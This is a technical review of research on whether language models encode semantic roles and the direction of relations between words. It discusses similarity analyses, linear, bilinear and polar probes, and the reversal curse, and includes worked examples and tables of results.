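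2. Compute the similarity of every pair, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ numbers.
3. Do the same for a second source, such as human ratings, brain scans or vectors built to contain only one kind of information.
4. Correlate the two lists of numbers.

A high correlation means that sentences close together in one source tend to be close together in the other. The two sources' vectors can have different lengths, and the method doesn't train a classifier, which could learn the answer from labels. But everything in the vector affects the result, including information unrelated to roles.

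Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used the method to test whether a verb's hidden state reflects its subject. Their sentences included "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and "The cars by the doctors are ugly", and they took the vector of "is" or "are" from BERT's last layer. For comparison, they built three sets of artificial vectors from GloVe's fixed word vectors. The first set joined each verb to its subject, the second to the other noun in the sentence, and the third to a random noun from outside the sentence. The table shows how well the similarities among the vectors in each set matched those among BERT's vectors.

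| Sentence type | Verb and subject | Verb and other noun | Verb and random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| With a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |

Both nouns influence the verb's vector, but the subject influences it more, even though the other noun is closer to the verb. The differences are small but consistent across 100 samples of 200 sentences. However, the subject is also the first noun in all of these sentences. A second experiment removed this confound for pronouns. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", the pronoun refers to the second noun. If "himself" is replaced with "him", the pronoun can refer to the first noun. The pronoun's vector matched the correct noun better in both cases (0.717 against 0.696, and 0.726 against 0.715).

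These results concern grammatical links, since "The doctors are ugly" describes no action. The third experiment used BERT's [CLS] token, a special token at the start of the input that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. For sentences like "The person moves a lamp", the similarity between two sentences' [CLS] vectors correlated at 0.301 with the similarity between their verbs, 0.185 with that between their objects and 0.113 with that between their subjects. The vector thus reflects even the subject's identity only weakly.

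### Swapped roles against changed syntax

Denning and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to roles. In their first experiment, they wrote 94 reversible base sentences and four variants of each. They compared each variant with its base sentence in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). All four models had been trained only to predict words, with no later training on human feedback.

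The vectors came from the [CLS] token in BERT and from the full stop in the other models. Because a few hidden units with very large values can dominate cosine similarity, the researchers first rescaled each unit using its average and spread in a large collection of text. For the human comparison, they analysed ratings from 117 people, who scored pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). Each person rated only one pair of each type, mixed with unrelated pairs that hid the study's purpose.

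| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Syntax | Rank in all four models | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | opposite | same | 1 (most similar) | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different | 2 | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | 3 | high |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | opposite | different | 4 | low |

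The first two rows matter most because both variants keep the base sentence's nouns and verb. In every model, the swapped sentence was closer to the base than the passive with the same meaning was, whereas people rated the passive as closer. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of sentence sets that followed the models' ranking was 95 to 100 percent in BERT and 77 to 91 percent in Llama 2. The result held across layers. People rated the swapped sentence about as low in similarity to the base as the sentence in the last row, which has opposite roles, different syntax and different words.

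For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and distance are two forms of the same measurement:

$$\lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(h_1, h_2)$$

In the experiment, swapping "the lawyer" and "the author" moves the sentence vector less than making the sentence passive. But the passive also adds "was" and "by", which makes the sentence two words longer and moves the full stop two places. Some of the movement attributed to syntax may come from these simpler changes.

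A linear probe can detect even a slight shift in a consistent direction, so a small movement doesn't mean that the information is missing. Denning and colleagues don't claim that it does, since their conclusion is about how strongly roles influence the representation.

### What a summary vector can miss

A model may also hold role information that is missing from the vector researchers use to represent the sentence. A next-word model need not collect everything at the full stop, because it can attend directly to "lawyer", "saved" and "author" when it predicts later words. Probes at the nouns themselves, such as those Papadimitriou and colleagues applied to swapped sentences, do detect a change.

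Denning and colleagues repeated their first experiment with the average of all token vectors and found much the same pattern. However, averaging can erase roles. If a model adds a role vector to each noun's entity vector, the average stays the same when the lawyer and the author swap roles, even though a probe could read the role of either noun. The average therefore can't show whether individual tokens encode roles.

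### Twelve constructions

The second experiment tested whether role information is available in any part of the sentence vector, however small. With only plain actives and passives, a classifier could succeed by combining the order of the nouns with the presence of "by". Denning and colleagues therefore used twelve constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk", "The milk was given to the woman by the man" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". They used both role assignments and 50 sets of words for each construction, which made 1,200 sentences. They count the woman as the patient, though many linguists would call her the recipient.

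The constructions varied in three features: active or passive, "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and plain or cleft ("It was ..."). When two sentences differed in one feature, their representations in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon were more similar if the sentences had the same roles than if they had opposite roles. BERT showed no significant difference. When the sentences differed in two or three features, the effect disappeared in Llama 2 and Persimmon and reversed in GPT-2. People rated pairs with the same roles as more similar whether one, two or three features differed.

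In all four models, pairs that differed in none of the three features were more similar when their roles were opposite than when their roles were the same. This comparison is uneven because two sentences with opposite roles can have exactly the same construction, as in "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk". Two different sentences with the same roles must differ in construction in some way that the three features don't cover, such as which phrase the cleft puts first.

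The researchers next used a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentence vectors, whether the sentences had the same or opposite roles. Chance accuracy was 0.50. They trained the classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible choices of two. Many results were significantly above chance, but most were below 0.60. Layer 5 of GPT-2 had the best average accuracy, with a confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667. Its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were held out, and it was at chance or below in nearly 35 percent of the tests.

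### What the attention heads add

Attention heads gave a clearer result. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Denning and colleagues recorded how strongly the nouns and the verb attended to one another, then gave a classifier the weights from both sentences. They limited this analysis to BERT because tokens in the other models can't attend to later words. The best head, in layer 11, reached an accuracy of 0.79, which hardly changed with the number of features that differed (from 0.801 with none to 0.784 with three). In most of the constructions, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and the patient attended more to the agent than the agent did to the patient.

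Choosing the best of 144 heads tends to raise the score, but chance alone would not produce such a stable one. The other objection is that attention weights show which tokens contribute to a vector but, as Lepori and McCoy note, not what information ends up in it.

The weights do, however, provide evidence about the tokens' hidden states in the layer below, because the head computes the weights from them. If the verb attends more to the agent than to the patient across many constructions, the hidden states of the two nouns must differ in a way that correlates with their roles. The difference might be the role itself or a combination of syntactic cues that identifies it. Either way, the head's success is indirect evidence that BERT's hidden states carry role information at the nouns and the verb. This counts against a general conclusion that hidden units contain little role information, and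 suggests that the [CLS] token was the wrong place to look for it.

Denning and colleagues calculated a human "accuracy" of 0.703, the share of participants who rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles when the sentences differed in one or two features. In a 2024 conference version of the study, which had ratings for only 12 of the 50 sets, the figure was 56.9 percent, and another 11.7 percent of participants rated both pairs equally. Nobody asked the participants who gave what to whom, and someone who understood both sentences perfectly might still rate them as similar because they share nearly all their words. The head's 0.79 is therefore not evidence that BERT identifies roles better than people do.

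### The difficulty of "same or different"

The task given to the classifier may also help explain the low scores on hidden units. Neither version of the paper discusses this problem, and this analysis is not Denning and colleagues'.

Suppose a model encodes roles perfectly in a single number, +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. The classifier receives the first sentence's number minus the second's:

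| First sentence | Second sentence | Roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| man gives (+1) | man gives (+1) | same | 0 |
| woman gives (−1) | woman gives (−1) | same | 0 |
| man gives (+1) | woman gives (−1) | opposite | +2 |
| woman gives (−1) | man gives (+1) | opposite | −2 |

A linear classifier with one number as input can only set a cut-off, and no cut-off separates 0 from both +2 and −2. If all four cases are equally common, it gets at most 75 percent right, even though the role information is perfect.

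Giving the classifier both vectors side by side doesn't help, nor does a richer code. Let $x_+$ and $x_-$ be the vectors for one construction with the man and with the woman as giver, and $y_+$ and $y_-$ those for another construction. A linear classifier scores a pair as $u \cdot x + v \cdot y$. Then

$$(u \cdot x_+ + v \cdot y_+) + (u \cdot x_- + v \cdot y_-) = (u \cdot x_+ + v \cdot y_-) + (u \cdot x_- + v \cdot y_+)$$

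The left side adds the scores of the two same-role pairs, and the right side adds those of the two opposite-role pairs. Since the totals are equal, the classifier can't place both same-role pairs above its cut-off and both opposite-role pairs below it. This is the exclusive-or problem again. The 75 percent limit applies whenever one construction always comes first, and holds on average when the order within each pair is random.

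How much this matters depends on how the researchers ordered their pairs. They report subtracting one vector from the other but don't say which was subtracted from which. Each test used exactly the four combinations in the table for each of the 50 sets, so an arbitrary order would have kept the scores near or below 0.75. GPT-2's best score was 0.995, and BERT's best attention head averaged 0.79. The order must therefore have contained information about the roles, unless the classifier was not linear or the input omitted the sign of the differences.

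That could happen by accident. If a program lists all the sentences in which the man is the giver before those in which the woman is, and takes pairs in list order, the difference for opposite roles is always +2, so a cut-off at 1 works. Denning and colleagues' published code should show whether this happened. The scores rule out the strongest objection, that the classifier could never have succeeded.

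Even with a helpful order, the classifier could do poorly on vectors that encode roles perfectly. The difference between two sentence vectors also reflects the sentences' constructions, and the classifier has to ignore that effect for two constructions absent from its training data. Suppose these constructions add 1.5 to the score when they appear in one order and subtract 1.5 in the other. With the list order described above, both same-role pairs could score 1.5, while the opposite-role pairs score 3.5 and 0.5. Three of the four pairs would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. An accuracy of 0.32 is therefore compatible with intact role information, but doesn't show that the vectors contain any.

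High scores are ambiguous too, because all 50 sets of nouns appeared in both training and testing. In each set, the choice of which noun counts as +1, such as the man or the woman, is arbitrary. With 768 or more numbers per vector, a classifier could learn a separate convention for each set instead of a general representation of agents.

The same algebra explains why an experiment by Lepori and McCoy failed. They used a linear classifier to predict whether a word was the subject of a verb in the same sentence, given BERT's vector for the verb and the GloVe vector for the other word. It did no better than always choosing the more common answer. To succeed, it would have had to score "doctors" above "cars" in one sentence and "cars" above "doctors" in the other. But the verb's vector adds the same amount to both words' scores within a sentence, so the same word scores higher in every sentence.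 The classifier therefore could not detect the link between verb and subject, which representational similarity analysis did detect.

A simple remedy is to have the probe identify the agent rather than judge whether two sentences match. Such probes do much better, and those of Dawlah and colleagues come close to perfect accuracy.

### Newer models

Zhang and McCoy trained linear probes to identify the subject and object of a sentence from a single vector, choosing from 77 occupations. In three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, the probes identified the subject of new sentences in 99.26 to 99.93 percent of cases and the object in 96.49 to 99.87 percent. Accuracy was also high when the probes used the vector at the full stop in Qwen3-8B and two other language models.

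Every occupation could fill either position, so the probes could not have identified the subject from the words alone. One vector can clearly hold this information. But because the subject always came first, the result doesn't show that the vector represents roles consistently across constructions like the twelve in Denning and colleagues' study.

In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) studied similarity rather than decodability. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups, starting each group from a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Within each group they added, removed or exchanged parts, so that sentences with different meanings shared most of their words. Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner, and 502 others rated pairs for similarity.

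The transformers included Llama 3 and an OpenAI embedding model. For comparison, the researchers built one model with a separate vector for each semantic role and another based on the event graphs of Abstract Meaning Representation. The table gives correlations for the 918 pairs within the six groups.

| Source of the similarities | Human ratings | Brain activity in language areas |
|---|---|---|
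| Average of fixed word vectors | 0.437 | −0.204 |
| Transformers, average of five | 0.639 | −0.045 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.698 | 0.070 |
| Event graphs | 0.533 | 0.047 |

The transformers represented sentences with exchanged roles as too similar, which agrees with Denning and colleagues' main result. They still matched human ratings much more closely than the word average, which ignores word order. The human ratings are a better standard than the brain data because they were highly consistent between raters. Their correlation with the brain data was close to zero, which Fodor and colleagues call surprising.

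Fodor and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs. Its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.838, higher than those of any vector or graph method. The role-based model also used GPT-4, to identify the roles in each sentence. A transformer asked about meaning can therefore treat exchanged roles much as people do. The study did not test GPT-4's hidden states, so it doesn't compare one model's ratings with its vectors. But the result suggests that some of the gap between people and models in Denning and colleagues' study comes from comparing people's answers to a question with distances between vectors.

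In the published reviews of *When word order matters*, one reviewer objected that a low correlation doesn't mean transformers fail to encode syntax, since their vectors may contain many other things that affect similarity. Fodor and colleagues agreed that their results don't show a lack of syntactic or role information, but defended the narrower claim that the brain's representations of these sentences are more sensitive to roles than the transformers'. Another reviewer pointed out that the choice of similarity measure could change the sign of a model's correlation with the brain data, so even this narrower claim depends partly on that choice.

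## Probes for the direction of a relation between two words

Cosine similarity and distance don't depend on the order of the two vectors. This isn't a problem when comparing whole sentences, because similarity has no direction. But some probes use these measures to find out how two words are related, and many relations have a direction. If Ann is the parent of Ben, a probe that gives (Ann, Ben) and (Ben, Ann) the same score can't identify the parent, whatever the hidden states contain.

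### Which probes can express direction

Suppose $w = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 2)$ are the hidden states of two words. A *bilinear* probe multiplies every number in one vector with every number in the other, and adds up the products with weights from a matrix $R$:

$$w^\top R\, v = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\, w_i v_j$$

The table compares this score, for three choices of matrix, with the distance and the offset between the two vectors. The matrices are

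$$I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| What the probe computes | $w$ first | $v$ first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 2 | 2 |
| Offset (first minus second) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Bilinear score with $I$ (the dot product) | 4 | 4 |
| Bilinear score with $R_1$ | 4 | 1 |
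| Bilinear score with $R_2$ | 3 | −3 |

Exchanging the words in a bilinear score has the same effect as transposing the matrix, since $v^\top R\, w = w^\top R^\top v$. The score therefore ignores order for every pair of words only if $R$ is symmetric. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + R^\top) + \tfrac{1}{2}(R - R^\top)$$

The symmetric part contributes the same amount in both orders, while the antisymmetric part's contribution changes sign. With $R_1$ these contributions are 2.5 and 1.5, so the total is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 in one order and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 in the other.

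$R_2$ has no symmetric part. Its score, $w_1 v_2 - w_2 v_1$, is the signed area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, used the same idea for relations among three to six words, with determinants in place of areas. In Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the determinants' signs were more consistent for words that a relation connected than for the same words regrouped so that the relation no longer connected them. Words from a single statement probably also appear in more regular positions in the text, which could account for part of the difference.

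Swapping two words reverses the sign of the offset between their vectors, $w - v$, so a linear probe on offsets can represent the direction of a relation. The probe computes $u \cdot (w - v)$ with a learned vector $u$, which is equivalent to ranking all words along a line and comparing the positions of the two. Joining the vectors end to end, as many probes do, gives a linear probe no more information about direction. Such a probe computes $a \cdot w + b \cdot v$, and swapping the words changes the result by $(a - b) \cdot (w - v)$, which also depends only on the offset.

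Some relations don't fit on a line. In the game of rock, paper, scissors, an offset probe for "beats" would need

$$u \cdot (\text{rock} - \text{scissors}) > 0, \quad u \cdot (\text{scissors} - \text{paper}) > 0, \quad u \cdot (\text{paper} - \text{rock}) > 0$$

But the three offsets add up to zero, so the three scores do too, and they can't all be positive. A bilinear probe can give all three winning pairs positive scores. For example, if the three vectors point 120 degrees apart, $R_2$ gives each pair the same positive score.

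### Reading the links of a sentence

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the structural probe, a linear map from hidden states to grammatical distances. They found such maps for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. Vigneaux and colleagues later used the same probe on the model pretrained on shuffled text.

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that every undirected tree corresponds to exactly one set of these distances. The distances therefore determine which words are linked, but not which word of a linked pair is the *head*, the one that the other depends on. As *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains, this is why Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for depth. That probe is trained to find a map under which the squared length of a word's vector matches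 the number of links between that word and the top of the tree.

Depth settles which word is the head, but it doesn't settle who bit whom:

| | The dog bit the child | The child bit the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of "bit", "dog", "child" | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Links between "dog" and "bit" | 1 | 1 |
| Links between "child" and "bit" | 1 | 1 |
| Links between "dog" and "child" | 2 | 2 |

A perfect structural probe would therefore return the same numbers for both sentences, because its target leaves out the labels on the links, not because of the hidden states. The annotation that Vigneaux and colleagues used has 42 kinds of link, of which "subject" and "object" differ here. The probe's map may well preserve this difference even though the distances don't show it, so *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) studies the mapped vectors themselves as well as the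 distances between them.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe that also reads the labels. Their *polar probe* is still a single linear map $B$, but it uses the offset $B(h_i - h_j)$ in three ways:

1. Its squared length indicates how many links separate the words, as in the structural probe.
2. The line along which it points indicates the type of link. Training pushes offsets for the same type of link into line with one another and offsets for different types towards right angles. The average offset for each type serves as its prototype, and the probe picks the prototype with the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign.
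3. The sign of that similarity indicates which of the two words is the head.

In a two-dimensional example, the prototype for subjects is (1, 0) and the prototype for objects is (0, 1), each measured from the dependent word to its head. The word "bit" is at (0, 0).

| Position of | The dog bit the child | The child bit the dog |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| child | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

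In both sentences, each noun is at a squared distance of 1 from the verb and 2 from the other noun, as in the tree. But the dog and the child have changed places, and the polar probe can detect that. In this example, the type of link distinguishes the two sentences. The sign is the same in both because a verb is the head of both its subject and its object, so the direction of a grammatical link doesn't show who bit whom.

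Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on about 11,800 sentences of web text and tested whether offsets for the same type of link were more alike than offsets for different types. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

| Vectors | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95 |
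| Hidden states without a probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar probe on a model with random weights | 50 |

The structural probe did worse than no probe at all, presumably because its map discards differences between types of link. The score of 80 without a probe probably arises, as Diego-Simón and colleagues point out, because words of the same part of speech lie close together, so an offset from an article to a noun already differs from one between a noun and a verb. The random baseline is lower than expected, given how many semantic roles Ray Choudhury and Kalra's probes identified from a random BERT.

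A stricter score is the share of links for which the probe correctly identifies the two words, the link type and which word is the head. At layer 16, the best layer in each model, it was 70.2 percent for BERT-large, 62.9 percent for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and 60.6 percent for Mistral (7 billion). The causal mask may put Llama 2 and Mistral at a disadvantage, because it prevents a word's representation from drawing on later words, and subjects usually come before their verbs.

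These are averages over all types of link in ordinary text. A test on swapped sentences, like the one Papadimitriou and colleagues ran, would show how much the distinction between subject and object depends on syntax.

### When the input already contains the answer

Grammatical links are often a poor guide to the relation a reader cares about. "Bayer acquired Monsanto" and "the acquisition of Monsanto by Bayer" describe the same purchase but mention the companies in opposite orders. *Relation extraction* is the task of naming such a relation between two marked entities. *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) tested whether systems trained for this task represent the order of the arguments.

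Alt and colleagues trained several kinds of encoder, which turn a sentence into one vector, on 106,000 sentences. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the relation's first argument, such as the buyer, came before its second in the text. Always choosing the more common answer would be correct 54.7 percent of the time. In some versions, the encoder's input included vectors from uncased or cased BERT. In others, they also replaced the names of the entities with their type and grammatical role.

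| Encoder | Without BERT | With BERT (uncased / cased) | With BERT and names replaced (uncased / cased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.8 | 93.8 / 91.9 | 83.2 / 78.3 |
| Recurrent | 99.4 | 99.1 / 97.7 | 87.6 / 81.1 |
| Graph-based | 86.0 | 83.6 / 84.3 | 88.5 / 90.4 |
| Self-attention | 75.7 | 75.6 / 76.8 | 74.9 / 78.6 |

Five of the sixteen scores with BERT are above 90, but they are weak evidence about BERT because adding its vectors mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it. A plain sum of the token embeddings, with no encoder, reached 97.3.

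The likely explanation is that Alt and colleagues told the encoders where the arguments were. Each token's input included its offsets from both arguments. If the arguments are at positions $a$ and $b$ in a sentence of $T$ tokens, then adding up the difference between the two offsets over all tokens gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[(i - a) - (i - b)\big] = T\,(b - a)$$

which is positive exactly when the first argument comes first. The encoders used learned vectors for the offsets and not the raw numbers, but a sum of such vectors can carry the same information. The encoder thus receives the answer as input, and the probe measures whether it keeps it. An encoder that does its job well may have no reason to. The best system for relation extraction, self-attention with cased BERT and replaced names, scored only 78.6 on argument order.

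A probe can also score high on direction when the two sides of a relation are different kinds of thing. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *Probing Relational Knowledge in Language Models via Word Analogies*, put pairs of words into sentences like "What Paris is to France, Rome is to Italy". They joined RoBERTa's vectors for the four words and trained a small neural network on them to decide whether the analogy held. The probe had to reject three kinds of false analogy, each in a separate test. For comparison, they ran the same tests on offsets between fastText's fixed word vectors. The scores are averages over 40 relations, and guessing gives 50 percent.

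| False second pair | RoBERTa-large | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong partner (Rome and Spain) | 78.57 | 69.30 |
| Reversed (Italy and Rome) | 96.07 | 97.13 |
| Same type twice (Rome and Madrid) | 91.53 | 90.32 |

Direction was easier to predict than the exact relation for both RoBERTa and the fixed word vectors, and the fixed vectors did slightly better on direction. One would expect this if the probe recognises types, such as city and country. Cities and countries lie in different regions of the vector space, so the probe can detect a reversed pair because it has a country where a city should be. It can do this even if the model doesn't represent that Rome is the capital of Italy, let alone work out a direction from a sentence.

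Rezaee and Camacho-Collados argue that types may not fully explain the results, because reversed pairs were easier to reject than pairs whose two words share a type. For wholes and their parts, RoBERTa-large scored 92.35 on reversed pairs and 78.06 on same-type pairs. However, a reversed pair has the wrong type in both positions, while a pair like Rome and Madrid has it in only one, so a probe that relied entirely on types would also do better on reversed pairs.

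RoBERTa-large scored 99.15 on countries and capitals and 99.88 on animals and their categories, but only 70.14 on exact synonyms and 56.90 on one set of antonyms. Synonyms and antonyms are a useful check because these relations have no direction, so a "reversed" pair is as good an example as the original and a probe has nothing to find. A proper test of direction would use pairs where both sides have the same type and the order still matters, as with Ann and Ben.

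Other relation probes don't test direction, though their results can be mistaken for evidence about it. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, gave BERT 3,600 pairs of concepts and took the [CLS] token's vector for each. With BERT frozen, a linear classifier sorted 79 percent of new pairs into the correct one of three relation families (categories, parts and wholes, or functions). With randomly permuted labels, accuracy was close to chance. But the similarities between the vectors had a correlation of only 0.04 with a pattern in which pairs are alike if they belong to the same family and different otherwise. Fine-tuning BERT on the classification task raised accuracy to 90 percent and the correlation to 0.77.

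Gawin concludes that pretraining alone doesn't organise relations into abstract categories. The frozen model clearly contains information that can be decoded but has little influence on the vector as a whole. The rise in the correlation after fine-tuning is less surprising, since the training rewarded the same grouping that the correlation measures. The families also ignore direction. "Part of" and "has a" run in opposite directions, but both count as relations between parts and wholes. "Wheel, car" and "car, wheel" would therefore get the same label, and fine-tuning would have rewarded the model for placing them together.

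### Exchanging the two inputs

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, reported that a probe on BERT recognised pairs like "robin, bird" with 72.6 percent accuracy. Their negative examples were unrelated words and included no reversed pairs, so a probe that also accepted "bird, robin" would have scored just as well.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested reversal directly. They trained a bilinear probe with one matrix for each of six relations and one for unrelated words. For the vectors $e_w$ and $e_v$ of two nouns from different sentences, it predicts the relation with the highest score

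$$z_r = e_w^\top W_r\, e_v$$

They then swapped the nouns. If the probe labels "bird" as a more general term for "robin", it should label "robin" as a more specific term for "bird". For synonyms and antonyms, the label should stay the same. A pair counts as a success only if both labels are right.

The design excludes several shortcuts. No noun occurs in both training and test data, which prevents the vocabulary leakage that Ravichander and colleagues found. Each pair appears in only one order, so the probe can't learn reversals from examples. Cao and colleagues also trained probes on random vectors and subtracted those probes' scores from the scores of the probes trained on the model's vectors.

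The experiments used the last layer of three models. ModernBERT is a masked model with 395 million parameters. LLaDA is a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that learns to fill in many masked words using context on both sides. Llama 3.1 is a next-word model, also with 8 billion parameters. The table gives success rates after subtraction, where a perfect rate before subtraction is 1.

| Relation of the second word to the first | fastText | ModernBERT (masked) | LLaDA (diffusion) | Llama 3.1 (next-word) |
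|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general term | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| More specific term | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Whole | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Part | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Synonym | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Antonym | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the models generally capture direction poorly. Their scores are far below the 96 percent of Rezaee and Camacho-Collados, but the tasks differ too much for a comparison. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados used a probe that gave a yes-or-no answer about one relation at a time, with an example pair supplied, while Cao and colleagues used one that had to assign one of seven labels, twice, for words that were not in its training data.

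Much of the failure comes from the probe's difficulty identifying the relation at all. Before subtraction, Llama's F1 scores were 0.49 for more general terms and 0.46 for more specific ones. If these were roughly the chances of a correct answer in each order, and the two answers were independent, the probe would get about 23% of pairs right in both orders. The actual figure before subtraction was 25%, so the low scores don't show any special difficulty with reversal. Isolating direction would require knowing how often the probe repeats the original relation after the words are swapped and how often it fails in some other way, such as calling the words unrelated.

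The probe may also cause some of the inconsistent answers. Its answers are consistent under exchange if $W_{\text{specific}} = W_{\text{general}}^\top$, the matrices for wholes and parts are likewise transposes of each other, and the remaining matrices are symmetric. Training doesn't enforce these constraints. For Llama, each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, almost 17 million, and the probe had to learn the matrix for more general terms from 3,571 pairs of word meanings, though with many occurrences of each. A probe with the constraints built in would need fewer weights, but it would pass the exchange test whenever its original answer was right, so the test would add no information. Results on the exchange test therefore depend partly on the design of the probe.

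Cao and colleagues also measured where the information came from by removing either the word or its context from the vectors. For more general and more specific terms, removing the word lowered Llama's score by 0.17, nearly all of it, while removing the context lowered it by only 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. For ModernBERT, the two losses were about equal. Llama's success on direction thus depends mostly on the words' general meanings, which make "bird" a broader term than "robin" in any sentence.

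A model might represent which of two words is more general by placing them along a line, with general words at one end. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Limisiewicz and Mareček that recovered a word's depth in a hierarchy of concepts from about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors, for words in the same sentence. Parts and wholes seem harder to arrange this way. Cao and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Proietti and Lenci looked in Llama 2 for a single offset direction from parts to wholes and found one only within categories such as vehicles and mammals.

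### Facts learned in one direction

A model may also have to recall a relation it learned in training when the prompt mentions only one of the two entities. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. They tested this with invented celebrities, whom the models couldn't have known about beforehand. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that when a prompt gave such a description and asked for the name, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

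The reversal curse is different from confusing the two roles. The model fails to name Daphne Barrington when given the film she directed, but it doesn't conclude that the film directed her. A model may identify the direction of a relation perfectly when both entities are in the prompt and still show the reversal curse. Models that fail to produce the name can also choose it correctly from several options, so some researchers suspect that the models store the fact but fail to retrieve it.

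The reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law. Most things are mentioned rarely, so a fact about them may appear in only one order. They propose also training on reversed text, with names kept intact. The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns to fill in blanked-out text, reached about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0.

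Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked what differs inside a model that can infer the reverse of a fact it has learned (*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*). They trained next-word models of 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. A typical fact was "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall", meaning that Emily's husband is Julian. For half of the families, the training data contained all eight relations. For the other half, it omitted every "father" and "mother" fact, which the model had to infer from facts such as "son" and "daughter".

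All models learned their training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing ones. The outcome depended on *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation. With little of it, every model failed. With more, some models still failed while others became almost perfect. Kim and colleagues chose one model of each kind, with accuracy below 40 percent and above 98 percent, and tried three probes on the hidden states of the names:

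- A *linear* probe approximates the model's own computation from a person to the relative by a matrix and a constant vector.
- A *translational* probe adds a fixed offset $v_r$ to the person's vector $s$ and checks whether the result is close to the relative's vector $o$.
- A bilinear probe fits a matrix $M_r$ so that $s^\top M_r\, o$ is close to 1 for true facts and 0 for false ones.

A probe that used only the family name and the relation would be right a third of the time, because each family has three candidates for each relation. In the model that could reverse facts, the bilinear probe peaked at over 95 percent accuracy in layers 6 to 9, while the other two probes stayed near or below a third. In the other model, no probe found a coherent structure at any layer.

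The translational probe, which adds a fixed offset for each relation, worked only for husbands and wives, where each person has exactly one partner. Its failure on other relations is unsurprising. If adding the offset for "son" to Emily's vector and to Julian's vector gives their son's vector both times, then Emily and Julian must have the same vector.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the matrices behaved like the relations. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" should work for "wife", since

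$$s^\top M_{\text{husband}}\, o = o^\top M_{\text{husband}}^\top\, s$$

It did, in the same middle layers, and so did the transposes for "brother" and "sister". But these are weak tests of direction, because a symmetric matrix that encoded only "married to" would also pass, since Julian's wife is the person he is married to. The same goes for "sibling of", since the test assumes that each brother is paired with a sister. A better control would apply the "husband" matrix without transposing it, which should fail if the matrix encodes direction. The probe's high accuracy on all eight relations is stronger evidence, because "father" and "son" have no symmetric counterpart.

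Kim and colleagues trained and tested the probes on families for which the training data contained every fact in both directions, and the failing model had learned all those facts. The probes therefore failed even though the model had the information, presumably because it had memorised each direction in a form that none of the three probes could decode.

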